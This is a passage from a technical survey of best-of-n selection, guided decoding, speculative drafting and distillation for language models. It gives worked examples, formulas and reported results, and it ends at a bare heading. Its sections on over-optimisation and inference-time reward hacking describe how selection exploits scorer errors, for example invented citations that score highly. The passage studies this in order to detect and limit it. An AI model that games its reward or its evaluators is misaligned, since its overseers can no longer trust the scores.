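A high rate of intervention can also be a sign of poor performance. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, tested Nudging on six benchmarks with pairs drawn from nine models. Pairs in which the guide wrote more than about 20% of the tokens tended to do worse, and the correlation was statistically significant on three of the benchmarks. Their explanation is that the guide often performs poorly at the same difficult points as the reference model, and that its bad suggestions make the text harder to continue, which triggers more interventions. The correlation alone can't establish this, because a weak reference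 model might both be uncertain more often and make more mistakes.

Capping the rate at 15% made difficult pairs worse, so the rate appears to be a symptom and not the cause. It is still useful, because an operator can measure it on a small sample before paying for a full evaluation. Gan and colleagues propose BlendIn, which mixes the two models' distributions at uncertain positions:

alpha × guide's probability + (1 − alpha) × reference model's probability.

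Alpha, the guide's weight in the blend, is g/(g + p) plus a tenth of the probability that the reference model gives to the guide's most likely token, where g and p are the highest probabilities that the guide and the reference model give to any token. Suppose the reference model gives "it" 0.35 and "the" 0.01, while the guide gives "the" 0.30 and "it" 0.25. Alpha is 0.46, and the blend gives "it" 0.30 and "the" 0.14. BlendIn keeps "it", whereas Nudging would insert "the". The paper reports improvements of up to 50% on difficult pairs. But a confidently wrong guide would still have a strong influence, because alpha measures only confidence.

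### Drafting with a small model

Speculative sampling is a standard way to speed up a large language model. A small draft model writes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes little longer than generating one token. The software accepts each token with probability

min(1, large model's probability / draft model's probability).

At the first rejected token, speculative decoding draws a replacement from a corrected distribution, so the output has exactly the large model's distribution. Two methods adapt this idea to selecting among candidates.

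Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, let the small model draft the candidates for soft best-of-n. The candidates are steps in a solution to a reasoning problem. If s is the small model's probability for a step and p the large model's, each step gets the adjusted reward

r + (1/beta) × log(p/s).

The software picks a step at random with weights exp(beta × adjusted reward), which equal exp(beta × r) × p/s, where r is the unadjusted reward and p and s are the step's probabilities under the large and small models. Since the small model proposes steps in proportion to s, the s cancels, leaving the large model's tilted distribution. With beta at 1, the adjustment lowers a step's reward by 1.39 if the small model gives it four times the probability that the large model does. If the chosen step's adjusted reward is below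 a threshold, the software discards the step and runs soft best-of-n with the large model instead.

The saving comes from having the large model process finished drafts in one parallel pass instead of slowly generating text itself. However, the guarantee of a good approximation requires many drafts. For rewards between 0 and 1, a coverage coefficient of 10 between the two models and a KL divergence of at most 0.1 nats, it requires about 700 drafts when beta is 1 and 2 million when beta is 5. The guarantee also applies to the version without the fallback to the large model. Geuter and colleagues added the fallback because it improved results.

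The experiments used drafts from 1.5B and 1.7B Qwen models with 7B and 14B target models, and a 7B process reward model as the scorer. Accuracy was higher than with soft best-of-n on the small model, and in some settings higher than with soft best-of-n on the large one. Delay fell by up to 28%. The method requires a third model in memory, and in these experiments each model had its own GPU.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, remove the separate scorer. They train the small draft model with SFT and then DPO, and leave the large model frozen. The usual acceptance rule would undo the effect of this training, because it reproduces the large model's distribution. It would also reject most drafts. With a 125-million-parameter draft model and OPT-6.7B, the acceptance rate fell from 33% to 8% after preference training.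 They therefore use the draft model's probability from before DPO in the denominator of the acceptance ratio, so that preferred tokens are not penalised for becoming more likely.

They state that the algorithm reproduces the tilted distribution if the draft model's training was ideal. In general it does not, even for a single token. Suppose the large model gives "it" a probability of 0.9 and "air" 0.1. The draft model gives each 0.5 before DPO, and 0.2 and 0.8 after it. The tilted distribution then gives "air" a probability of 31%. The algorithm drafts "air" 80% of the time and accepts it with probability 0.1/0.5. Every rejection produces "it", because the replacement rule gives "air" no weight, so the algorithm outputs "air" only 16% of the time.

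The measured results are still good. They are average rewards and times per response on one L40S GPU, with responses of up to 128 tokens. Best-of-n used ten draws for Llama and five for OPT.

| Large model | Unsteered | Best-of-n | Reward-shifted drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.63, 6.5 s | 6.37, 58.0 s | 6.14, 10.7 s |
| OPT-6.7B | 3.21, 5.5 s | 3.28, 22.7 s | 3.88, 7.8 s |
| OPT-13B | 3.13, 9.5 s | 3.49, 69.4 s | 4.06, 13.6 s |

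On Llama, drafting achieved about two thirds of best-of-10's gain in less than a fifth of the time. Ten draws took nine times as long as one, which suggests that the software did not generate them efficiently in parallel, so a better implementation of best-of-n could narrow the gap. Drafting was slower than the unsteered model in every row. It also requires preference training, though only for a small model. Li and colleagues warn that a draft model aligned for one task may not work well on others.

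### Moving selection into the weights

An operator who has chosen a scorer and a value of n can train the model to imitate best-of-n. After this distillation, the operator needs only one draw and no scorer.

The target is the best-of-n distribution, which is the tilted distribution for a reward of log u and a beta of n − 1, where u is the share of reference answers that score lower. Amini, Vieira and colleagues derive a training objective from it in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, a paper from 2024. Minimising the KL divergence of the trained model q from this target is the same as maximising

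(n − 1) × (average of log u) − KL(q ‖ p),

where p is the reference model. Developers can do this with ordinary reinforcement learning. The difficulty is estimating u, which requires drawing and scoring many reference answers for each training prompt.

BOND, published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2024, trains a model in stages to imitate best-of-n sampling with a large n. The better of two best-of-2 answers is the best of four ordinary ones, so a model that has learned to imitate best-of-2 can serve as the starting point for another round. After k perfect rounds, the model would match best-of-2^k. In practice, each round introduces errors that carry over to the next.

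BoNBoN, from the paper by Gui and colleagues on the near-optimality of best-of-n, draws n answers per prompt and trains on the best and the worst. One part of the loss is ordinary SFT on the best answer. The other controls how much more the best answer's log-probability should rise than the worst one's. If the model matched best-of-n exactly, this difference would average

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

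which is about 18 nats for n = 8. Knowing this number removes the need to tune the strength of the penalty by trial and error, as DPO requires.

Distillation takes a lot of compute at the start. For the 8B model and 8B scorer, drawing and scoring eight 500-token answers to each of 60,000 prompts takes 7.7 × 10^18 operations. If training on the best and worst answers takes as many operations as the DPO run, the total is 1.3 × 10^19. Best-of-8 adds 1.2 × 10^14 operations per answer, so distillation uses less compute overall after about 110,000 answers. After distillation, the operator cannot change n or replace the scorer without training again, and the trained model may imitate best-of-n poorly on prompts unlike those in training.

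InfAlign, which Balashankar, Sun and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the model to work well with selection. Standard preference training optimizes the quality of a single draw, which can be the wrong goal if a scorer will later choose among several. Suppose one model always writes answers worth 0.7, while another writes answers worth 1.0 30% of the time and 0.4 otherwise. The first is better for single draws, averaging 0.7 against 0.58. But if a perfect scorer picks the best of eight answers, the second averages 0.97 and the first still averages 0.7.

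Balashankar and colleagues show that the best model for a given selection procedure is the solution to an RLHF problem with a transformed reward. Their method converts each score to its quantile among the reference model's answers, then applies a function suited to the procedure. For best-of-n, the function rises steeply near the top, so training favours occasional excellent answers over consistently decent ones. When an attacker tries repeatedly until the model gives a harmful answer, the worst draw matters, so the function penalises the lowest quantiles most.

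InfAlign saves no compute on later answers, because after training the model, the operator must still draw and score n candidates for each answer. The trained model may also perform worse when it generates only one candidate, for instance if the operator turns selection off during busy hours.

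## When the scorer is wrong

Best-of-n returns the response with the highest score, even if that score is a mistake. Each extra draw adds a chance of finding a good response, but also of finding one that the scorer badly overrates. If n is large enough, best-of-n picks overrated responses most of the time, so true quality falls while scores keep rising, a problem called over-optimisation.

### A worked example

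Suppose 30% of the reference model's responses are good, 69% ordinary and 1% bad. The scorer gives good responses 0.8, ordinary ones 0 and bad ones 1, perhaps because the bad ones contain impressive but invented citations.

Best-of-n returns a good response if the draws include at least one good response and no bad ones. The chance of drawing no bad ones is 0.99^n, and the chance that every draw is ordinary is 0.69^n. The chance of returning a good response is therefore

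0.99^n − 0.69^n.

| n | Good | Ordinary | Bad | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 73% | 23% | 4% | 0.63 |
| 10 | 88% | 2% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 64 | 53% | 0% | 47% | 0.89 |
| 256 | 8% | 0% | 92% | 0.98 |

Quality peaks near n = 10, but the peak doesn't show up in the scores. It would barely show up in an accuracy test on random pairs either, because the scorer misorders a pair only when exactly one of the two responses is bad, which happens 2% of the time. By comparison, the reward model that Mudgal and colleagues used disagreed with human judges on 29% of pairs.

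### Measuring the decline

Researchers had often seen this effect before Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it systematically. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, took the place of people:

1. A GPT-3 model with SFT wrote pairs of responses.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the response to which it gave the higher score.
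3. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised against a proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and measured the results with the gold model.

The gold reward rose and then fell with both methods, but along different curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, the gains were

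best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d),

with a and b fitted separately for each method. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, best-of-n would peak at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 draws. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the reference model before reaching its peak, so the same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy's score. Larger proxies and more data both improved results. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training a proxy four times on the same comparisons did not.

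Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Half of any gain in score is then a gain in true quality, which keeps rising however strong the selection. Gao and colleagues conclude that a decline requires noise with a different distribution or some other kind of error, such as a flaw that affects the highest-scoring responses.

The gold model was probably easier to imitate than people are, because its labels were perfectly consistent and the proxies had the same architecture. The exact numbers may therefore not apply to human preferences. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. These methods evidently over-optimise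 even without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can gain more than

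σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of m independent normal values is only about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. Moving further than about log(pM) nats from the reference model therefore gains nothing and risks over-optimisation.

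The experiment used a 70B gold model, proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters and up to 8,192 draws. The highest gold reward that best-of-n reached grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only 41%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well. The number of prompts also rose with the number of comparisons, from two prompts at 600 comparisons to 1,000 prompts at 300,000, so the experiment does not separate the effect of more data from the effect of more varied data.

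### Ensembles and shared errors

One remedy is to score each response with several reward models and use the average or the lowest score. This works if the models make different mistakes. In the worked example, suppose half of the bad responses get a high score from every model, while the rest get a low score from at least one. Using each response's lowest score then raises the chance that best-of-64 returns a good response from 53% to 73%, and the chance that best-of-256 does from 8% to 28%. The chance still falls as the number of candidates grows, but more slowly than with a single model.

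*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested ensembles of reward models in both reinforcement learning and reranking. Ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when their members were pretrained with different random seeds rather than only fine-tuned with different ones. Even the better ensembles had flaws that optimisation could exploit, because all their members made similar errors.

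*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical account of ensembles of scorers. As an ensemble grows, independent errors average out, and the resulting policy approaches the optimal policy for the scorers' mean reward. If the scorers share a bias, the mean is biased too.

The limit can arrive quickly. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* analyses a simplified case with two possible answers and m equally good models whose errors all have the same correlation c with one another. Under its assumptions, they are worth as much as

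m / (1 + c × (m − 1))

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than two.

### The dispute over best-of-n

The disagreement between Huang and colleagues and Sriraman and Block over whether a well-chosen n makes best-of-n optimal comes down to their assumptions.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
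| Measure of success | Average true reward | Win rate |
| Scorer's error | Average squared error in the scores | Share of random pairs ordered wrongly |
| Coverage | Average of q/p under the target q | How much of q exceeds M times p |
| Best-of-n with the best n | Suboptimal in general | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |

For rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n falls short of the target's average reward by at most a constant times

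C × log(1/e) / n + e × √n,

where C is the coverage coefficient and e is the scorer's root-mean-square error. The first term shrinks as more draws make it easier to find good responses. The second grows because more draws also turn up more of the scorer's errors. At the best n, the loss is roughly proportional to e^(2/3), while the lower bound for all methods is proportional to e. If e is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and coverage. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which no choice of n avoids the larger loss.

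Best-of-n achieves the better rate, up to a logarithmic factor, if the largest value of q/p is small, not just its average. For the tilted distribution in the sky example, with beta at 1, the average is 1.8 and the largest value is 3.4. For long responses, the largest value can be exponentially larger than the average.

In best-of-n, n controls both the search for good responses and the reliance on the scorer. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which adds a caution setting. (They call it beta, but a higher value means weaker steering.)

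1. Draw n responses and score them.
2. Find the cut-off at which the average of max(0, score − cut-off) equals the caution setting.
3. Give any response the weight max(0, score − cut-off) / caution.
4. Draw another n responses. Go through them in order, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, and return the first one accepted.
5. If none is accepted, return one further draw.

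In the worked example with many draws, a caution of 0.25 puts the cut-off at 0, because 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.25. Good responses have a weight of 3.2, bad ones 4 and ordinary ones 0. The algorithm returns a good response 96% of the time, and more draws do not change this. But lowering the caution to 0.01 reduces the share of good responses to 77%, and lowering it to 0.002 reduces the share to zero.

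The weights grow linearly with the score, not exponentially as in the tilted distribution, so a few extreme scores have less influence. The growth is linear because a chi-squared penalty replaces the KL penalty. The chi-squared penalty is half the amount by which the output distribution's own coverage coefficient exceeds one. With the caution near e/√C and enough draws, the algorithm matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. For any fixed caution, the guarantee still holds however many draws the operator adds, though performance can decline as n grows if it starts above the guaranteed level.

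Sriraman and Block instead bound the loss in win rate by a constant times

n × w × log(1/w) + excess,

where w is the share of random pairs that the scorer orders wrongly. The excess is the sum of max(0, q − M × p) over all responses, with M equal to n / log(1/w). It measures how much of the target distribution is out of reach with n draws. If the target always gives the scattering answer, which has a reference probability of 0.1, the excess is 0.6 when M is 4 and zero when M is 10. They prove a lower bound of nearly the same form for every selection method, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal.

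They also propose a simple variant that more draws do not harm:

1. Choose M, the strength of selection.
2. Draw N responses and rank them by score.
3. Keep the top N/M, rounded up.
4. Return one of these at random.

When M is 10, the method returns a random response from the top tenth. In the worked example, a tenth of those responses are bad, so the method returns a good response 90% of the time whether N is 1,000 or 100,000. If N is no larger than M, the method is ordinary best-of-N. The paper is purely theoretical, and Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice where operators don't need this protection.

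The two sets of results are compatible because one concerns win rate and the other average reward. Suppose 99% of responses are worth between 0.49 and 0.50, and the other 1% are worth 1. A method that always returns the best of the 99% has a win rate of 99% against the reference model. Always returning one of the top 1% raises the win rate only to 99.5%, but doubles the average reward. Huang and colleagues prove their negative results with rare responses of this kind, which have little effect on win rate.

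The two analyses also make different assumptions about the scorer. Multiplying every score by 10 leaves the order of every pair unchanged but can greatly increase the squared error. If most responses are almost equally good, tiny errors in the scores can reverse many pairs. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a good average reward. They also show that, measured by win rate, InferenceTimePessimism's loss can be arbitrarily many times larger than their variant's. When every response is either right or wrong, average reward and win rate agree, and both analyses show that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly optimal.

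### Tests on school mathematics

Huang and colleagues tested their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, on GSM8K with several small reference models. When the scorer was OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy kept rising. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single draw from Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 draws.

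| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4B | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2B | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM | 3B | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | 7B | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The reported uncertainties are about one point, so only the OASST result shows a clear advantage. The comparison also favours the new algorithm, because Huang and colleagues chose the best caution setting but kept n fixed at 8,192. Sriraman and Block point out that best-of-n mostly did better in these experiments when n was well chosen.

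GSM8K cannot settle the dispute because its answers are either right or wrong, and under both theories best-of-n should do well in that setting, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A more informative test would use a task where quality varies by degree and some rare responses are much better or worse than the rest.

### Tuning the strength of selection

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, keep the existing selection methods and look for the strength at which true quality peaks. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, works as follows:

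1. Collect a sample of responses with both the scorer's scores and true scores, for example from people or a much stronger judge model.
2. Replace each of the scorer's scores with its quantile among the reference model's responses.
3. Estimate how average true quality changes with the strength of selection, and find the point where the change is zero.

For soft best-of-n, this is the beta at which true quality and the score's quantile are uncorrelated among the responses it returns. If the correlation is positive, stronger selection would help, and if it is negative, selection is already too strong. In the worked example, HedgeTune would choose n = 10 for best-of-n. Soft best-of-n on the raw scores does best with beta near 5.6. When n is large, it returns a good response 89% of the time at that beta, but only 35% of the time with beta at 20.

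The method relies on a theorem that, as selection gets stronger, true quality either moves in one direction or has a single turning point. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but that is too general. Suppose a response is worth 1 if its score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. Best-of-n then has an average quality of 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 50 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, which gives two turning points. The theorem holds for best-of-n if quality rises with the score up to some point and falls after it. Without that condition, HedgeTune could settle on a low point, so checking quality across the whole range of n is safer.

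In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relation between score and quality for the top 5% of 60,000 responses to a single prompt. With about 50 or more draws, soft best-of-n with a tuned beta achieved roughly 10% more true reward than best-of-n. They also trained small proxies on a gold model's preferences, with 25% of the labels wrong in some runs. When over-optimisation appeared, tuning found the peak in true reward. It was best not to steer at all if a proxy consistently disagreed with the gold model.

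*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the same maximum reward to every response that scores above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. The threshold for each prompt is the steered model's average original score on that prompt, which the method estimates from samples of the reference model's responses.

In the worked example, if the maximum reward multiplies a response's probability by 55 before normalisation, 93% of responses are good and a bad response has no advantage over a good one. Once the factor exceeds 276, the threshold rises above 0.8 and only bad responses receive the reward. The cap limits how far the output can move from the reference model, but it does not correct the scorer. Wang and colleagues assume that the original scores represent what the user wants.

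### Learning how much to trust each model

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* extends tuning to several models at once. SLOP, a "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool", adds up the models' scores, each multiplied by a weight. A language model's score is the log-probability it gives to the response. The weights can be negative, so a scorer that is reliably wrong can still be useful. The calibration takes four steps:

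1. Draw candidates from the reference model for a set of calibration prompts, and obtain their true rewards.
2. Score every candidate with every model, and start with all weights at 1.
3. Adjust the weights by gradient ascent to increase the average true reward under soft best-of-n, with an optional penalty on large weights.
4. Use the resulting weights to select among candidates for new prompts.

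One experiment combined four small language models on GSM8K, with 200 questions for calibration and 1,119 for testing. Each model in turn supplied the candidates. The table gives accuracy averaged over pools of 20 to 200 candidates. Best-of-n used whichever score worked best, either a single model's or the unweighted sum. SLOP returned the candidate with the highest weighted score.

| Reference model | Single draw | Best-of-n | SLOP |
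|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

SLOP improved on best-of-n by one to three points for the weaker models and not at all for the strongest. Phi-3.5-mini received the largest weight in every pool, and a single draw from it was more accurate than SLOP with any of the other three as the reference model. The calibration may therefore have mainly identified which model was most reliable. The experiments did not cover safety or other preferences, where true rewards are much harder to obtain.

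### What each remedy needs to know

All these remedies need some information that the scores themselves do not contain.

| Remedy | What the operator needs in advance |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n with a well-chosen n | True quality at several values of n |
| Ensemble | Reward models with different errors |
| InferenceTimePessimism | The highest possible score, and either the scorer's squared error and the coverage or true rewards for tuning the caution |
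| Random choice from the top N/M | The scorer's pairwise error and the coverage, or true comparisons for tuning M |
| HedgeTune | True scores for a sample of responses |
| Capped rewards | A scorer whose original scores are right, and a suitable maximum |
| SLOP | True rewards for the calibration prompts, and scores from every model |

Even a sample with true scores can miss the problem. In the worked example, 100 random responses have a 37% chance of including no bad ones, and tuning on such a sample would make a larger n always look better. Drawing many responses and having people judge those the scorer ranks highest is more informative, because strong selection would return those responses.

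## How selection methods are evaluated

Over-optimisation can raise a scorer's ratings while the answers get worse, so researchers need other measures to evaluate a selection method. No common measure is enough by itself.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | Average improvement on a reward model's scale | Whether people agree |
| Win rate | How often a judge prefers the method's response | How much better it is |
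| Preference rate | The same as win rate, from −100% to +100% | How many comparisons were ties |
| Length-controlled win rate | Estimated win rate if both responses were equally long | Other biases of style, and any real value of the extra text |
| KL divergence | How far the output has moved from the reference model's | Whether the change is an improvement |
| Diversity | How much the responses differ | Whether the differences are useful |
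| Fluency | How natural the text is, often its probability under another language model | Whether the text is true or helpful |
| Separate helpfulness and harmlessness scores | A gain in one at the expense of the other | Which balance people want |

Win rates also depend on the opponent. When Liu and colleagues tested RAM, they fine-tuned the same 8B model separately for each task. Without an aligner, the fine-tuned model won 4% of comparisons against GPT-4 and 54% against the reference summaries of Reddit posts. A preference rate of +20% can mean 60 wins and 40 losses in 100 comparisons, or 20 wins and 80 ties.

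Diversity and fluency scores are mainly useful for detecting problems, since strong selection can make responses nearly identical and token-level steering can break grammar. High scores don't establish quality, because random words are diverse and a sentence repeated ten times can score as fluent if fluency is measured by probability.

A combined score can hide a large loss on one measure, as it did for MARA. In the most extreme case reported in *Token-level Accept or Reject*, a classifier trained only to reduce harm gave Mistral-7B-v0.2 preference rates of +41% for harmlessness, −92% for helpfulness and −1% for both together.

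### Correcting for length

Judge models tend to prefer longer answers, and so do many reward models, so a method can win by selecting for length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be without this advantage. They fit the judge's preferences with

P(win) = logistic(model term + c × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term),

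where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The model term represents general quality, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate. Suppose two models are equally good, c is 0.8 and one model's answers are always one standard deviation longer. That model wins 65% of comparisons before the correction and 50% after it.

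GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 23% when it was asked to be concise and 64% when it was asked to be detailed. Controlling for length narrowed this range to 42% to 52%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. However, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that length instructions still moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

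### Independent judges

A judge model can give the same response different scores on different calls. Suppose 16 answers are equally good and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will be about 1.8 points too high on average, although selection has gained nothing. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, remove this bias by using separate scores for selection and evaluation. With three scores per answer, they select on two and evaluate the winner with the third, then rotate the roles and average the results. They prove that the stored scores alone cannot give an unbiased estimate for a selector that uses all three. Getting that estimate takes only one new score for the winner.

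This does not help with an ordinary reward model, which gives the same wrong score every time. A second reward model can reveal some of those errors. Eisenstein and colleagues selected summaries with one reward model and scored them with others. The table shows average rewards for their largest models.

| Model that scores the result | One draw | Best-of-64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that selected | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
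| Another with the same pretraining | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Another with different pretraining | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

About a quarter of the apparent gain disappears with the most independent of these judges, and this share is nearly the same at every n from 2 to 64. Even that judge could share errors with the selecting model, because both learned from the same kind of preference data.

Many experiments evaluate selection in a way that does not correct for flaws in the training labels. In *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025), for example, a "picker" reward model selects responses and an "oracle" reward model, usually trained on the full training split of the same dataset, evaluates them. The oracle corrects for the picker's individual mistakes, but if the people who labelled the data liked confident answers too much, both models can learn that preference.

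*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge gives one extra point to answers with citations. Those answers may really be one point better, or every judge may be overrating them by one point. The scores and the amount of disagreement are the same in both cases. Only outside evidence, such as human judgements or a program that checks the answers, can distinguish them.

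Judges and reward models can also be biased toward related language models. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes how a judge can favour a model trained on data from a language model related to the judge. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that reward models also slightly favour text from the language model they were built on. A comparison between different reference models therefore needs a judge unrelated to any of them.

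### Test sets and needless refusals

Four test sets are common in this field.

| Test set | What an item contains | Who judges new responses |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | A conversation with two possible replies and a person's choice between them | Often a judge model, comparing the new reply with the chosen one |
| AlpacaEval 2 | One of 805 everyday instructions | GPT-4 Turbo, comparing the response with one of its own |
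| HEx-PHI | A harmful request | A judge model or reward model |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | A prompt with two answers, safety labels and separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness | Often one model for each quality |

The human labels in HH-RLHF apply only to the original replies, so each new method's replies need new judgements. The labels are also hard to predict. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), an ensemble of small reward models agreed with 66% of the labels on the 8,552 test pairs. Researchers often use only part of a test set. For example, Hu and colleagues used 100 HEx-PHI requests.

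A safety evaluation should include harmless requests and report how many the method refuses, as GGRO's did, because a model that refuses everything would do very well on harmful requests alone. Suppose one method refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and 5 of 100 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. Another refuses 98 of the harmful requests and 40 of the harmless ones. The second method looks safer on the harmful requests, but many users would find it much worse.

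### Sampling error

With m prompts and no ties, the 95% margin of error for a win rate p is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / m).

For an even split, the 95% margin of error for the win rate is 9.8 percentage points with 100 prompts, 5.7 with 300, and 3.5 with 805. The preference rate is twice the win rate, minus 100%, so its margin is twice as large. With 300 prompts that margin is 11.3 points, so a preference rate of +10% could be due to chance.

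Ties reduce the error. If w and l are the shares of wins and losses, the margin for the preference rate is

1.96 × √((w + l − (w − l)²) / m).

With 300 prompts, half of them ties and the rest evenly split, the margin falls to 8 points.

When two methods answer the same prompts, Shah and Li recommend taking the difference on each prompt before averaging, which can make the comparison more precise. Suppose two methods win 60% and 55% of comparisons with the same opponent on 300 prompts. If the results are treated as separate samples, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of 7.9 points. Suppose also that the first method wins and the second loses on 10% of prompts, the reverse happens on 5%, and the results otherwise agree. Using the per-prompt differences then reduces the margin to 4.3 points.

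More candidates per prompt are not a substitute for more prompts, because candidates for the same prompt are not independent tests of a method. Margins of error also leave out the judge's bias, which adding prompts does not reduce.

### Testing reward models

Fully evaluating every possible scorer takes a lot of compute, so developers first test reward models on responses with known labels. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts covering factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, relevance and questions with several correct answers. In every category except the last, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

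In the safety category, each item has one response that declines the request and three that comply. Since only one response is correct, it must be the refusal. A reward model that always preferred refusals would get a perfect safety score, so this category does not test for needless refusals.

Malik and colleagues checked whether the benchmark predicts best-of-n results. They used 113 reward models to select among 16 responses from an 8B model trained with supervised fine-tuning, on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between benchmark score and average task performance was 0.87. They chose this fairly weak model because stronger ones produced too many correct responses for the choice of reward model to matter much. Most of the tasks have answers that software can check, so the correlation may be lower for ordinary preferences.

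They also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning with PPO, starting from the same 8B model, which averaged 54.1 before training. The best-of-16 and PPO columns cover different tasks.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine suited to the model and training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three deliberately poor ones | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
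| Five with a different base model or training prompts | 65.6–72.9 | 49.2–56.4 | 54.5–58.5 |

The paper gives no correlation for PPO, but one can calculate it from the published scores. Across all 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of 0.92 with best-of-16 performance and 0.72 with PPO performance. Without the three poor reward models, the correlations are 0.66 and −0.72. The negative correlation comes mostly from the five mismatched reward models, which scored well on the benchmark but helped less in training. Among the nine suitable ones, benchmark scores were almost unrelated to PPO performance. RewardBench 2 is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing a best-of-n scorer, but for PPO it mainly identifies very bad reward models.

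*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that better scores on the original RewardBench did not always lead to better results after RLHF. Training with a 7B reward model tended to make answers longer.

Reward model benchmarks predict downstream performance even less well when the goal is to match individual tastes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that scores on its own benchmark have a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n performance and 0.37 with PPO performance, while the correlations for two other benchmarks range from 0.03 to 0.14. The published values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, in which case even 0.37 could easily be chance.

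Best-of-n needs a scorer that can choose between responses to the same prompt, but some tests measure a different skill, such as ranking whole language models. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), one Skywork reward model's ranking of language models had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking, but the reward model agreed with human choices between two responses only 57% of the time. InternLM2-7B-Reward had a lower ranking correlation, 0.76, but agreed with 62% of the human choices, so it looks more promising for best-of-n.

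### Estimating quality for many values of n

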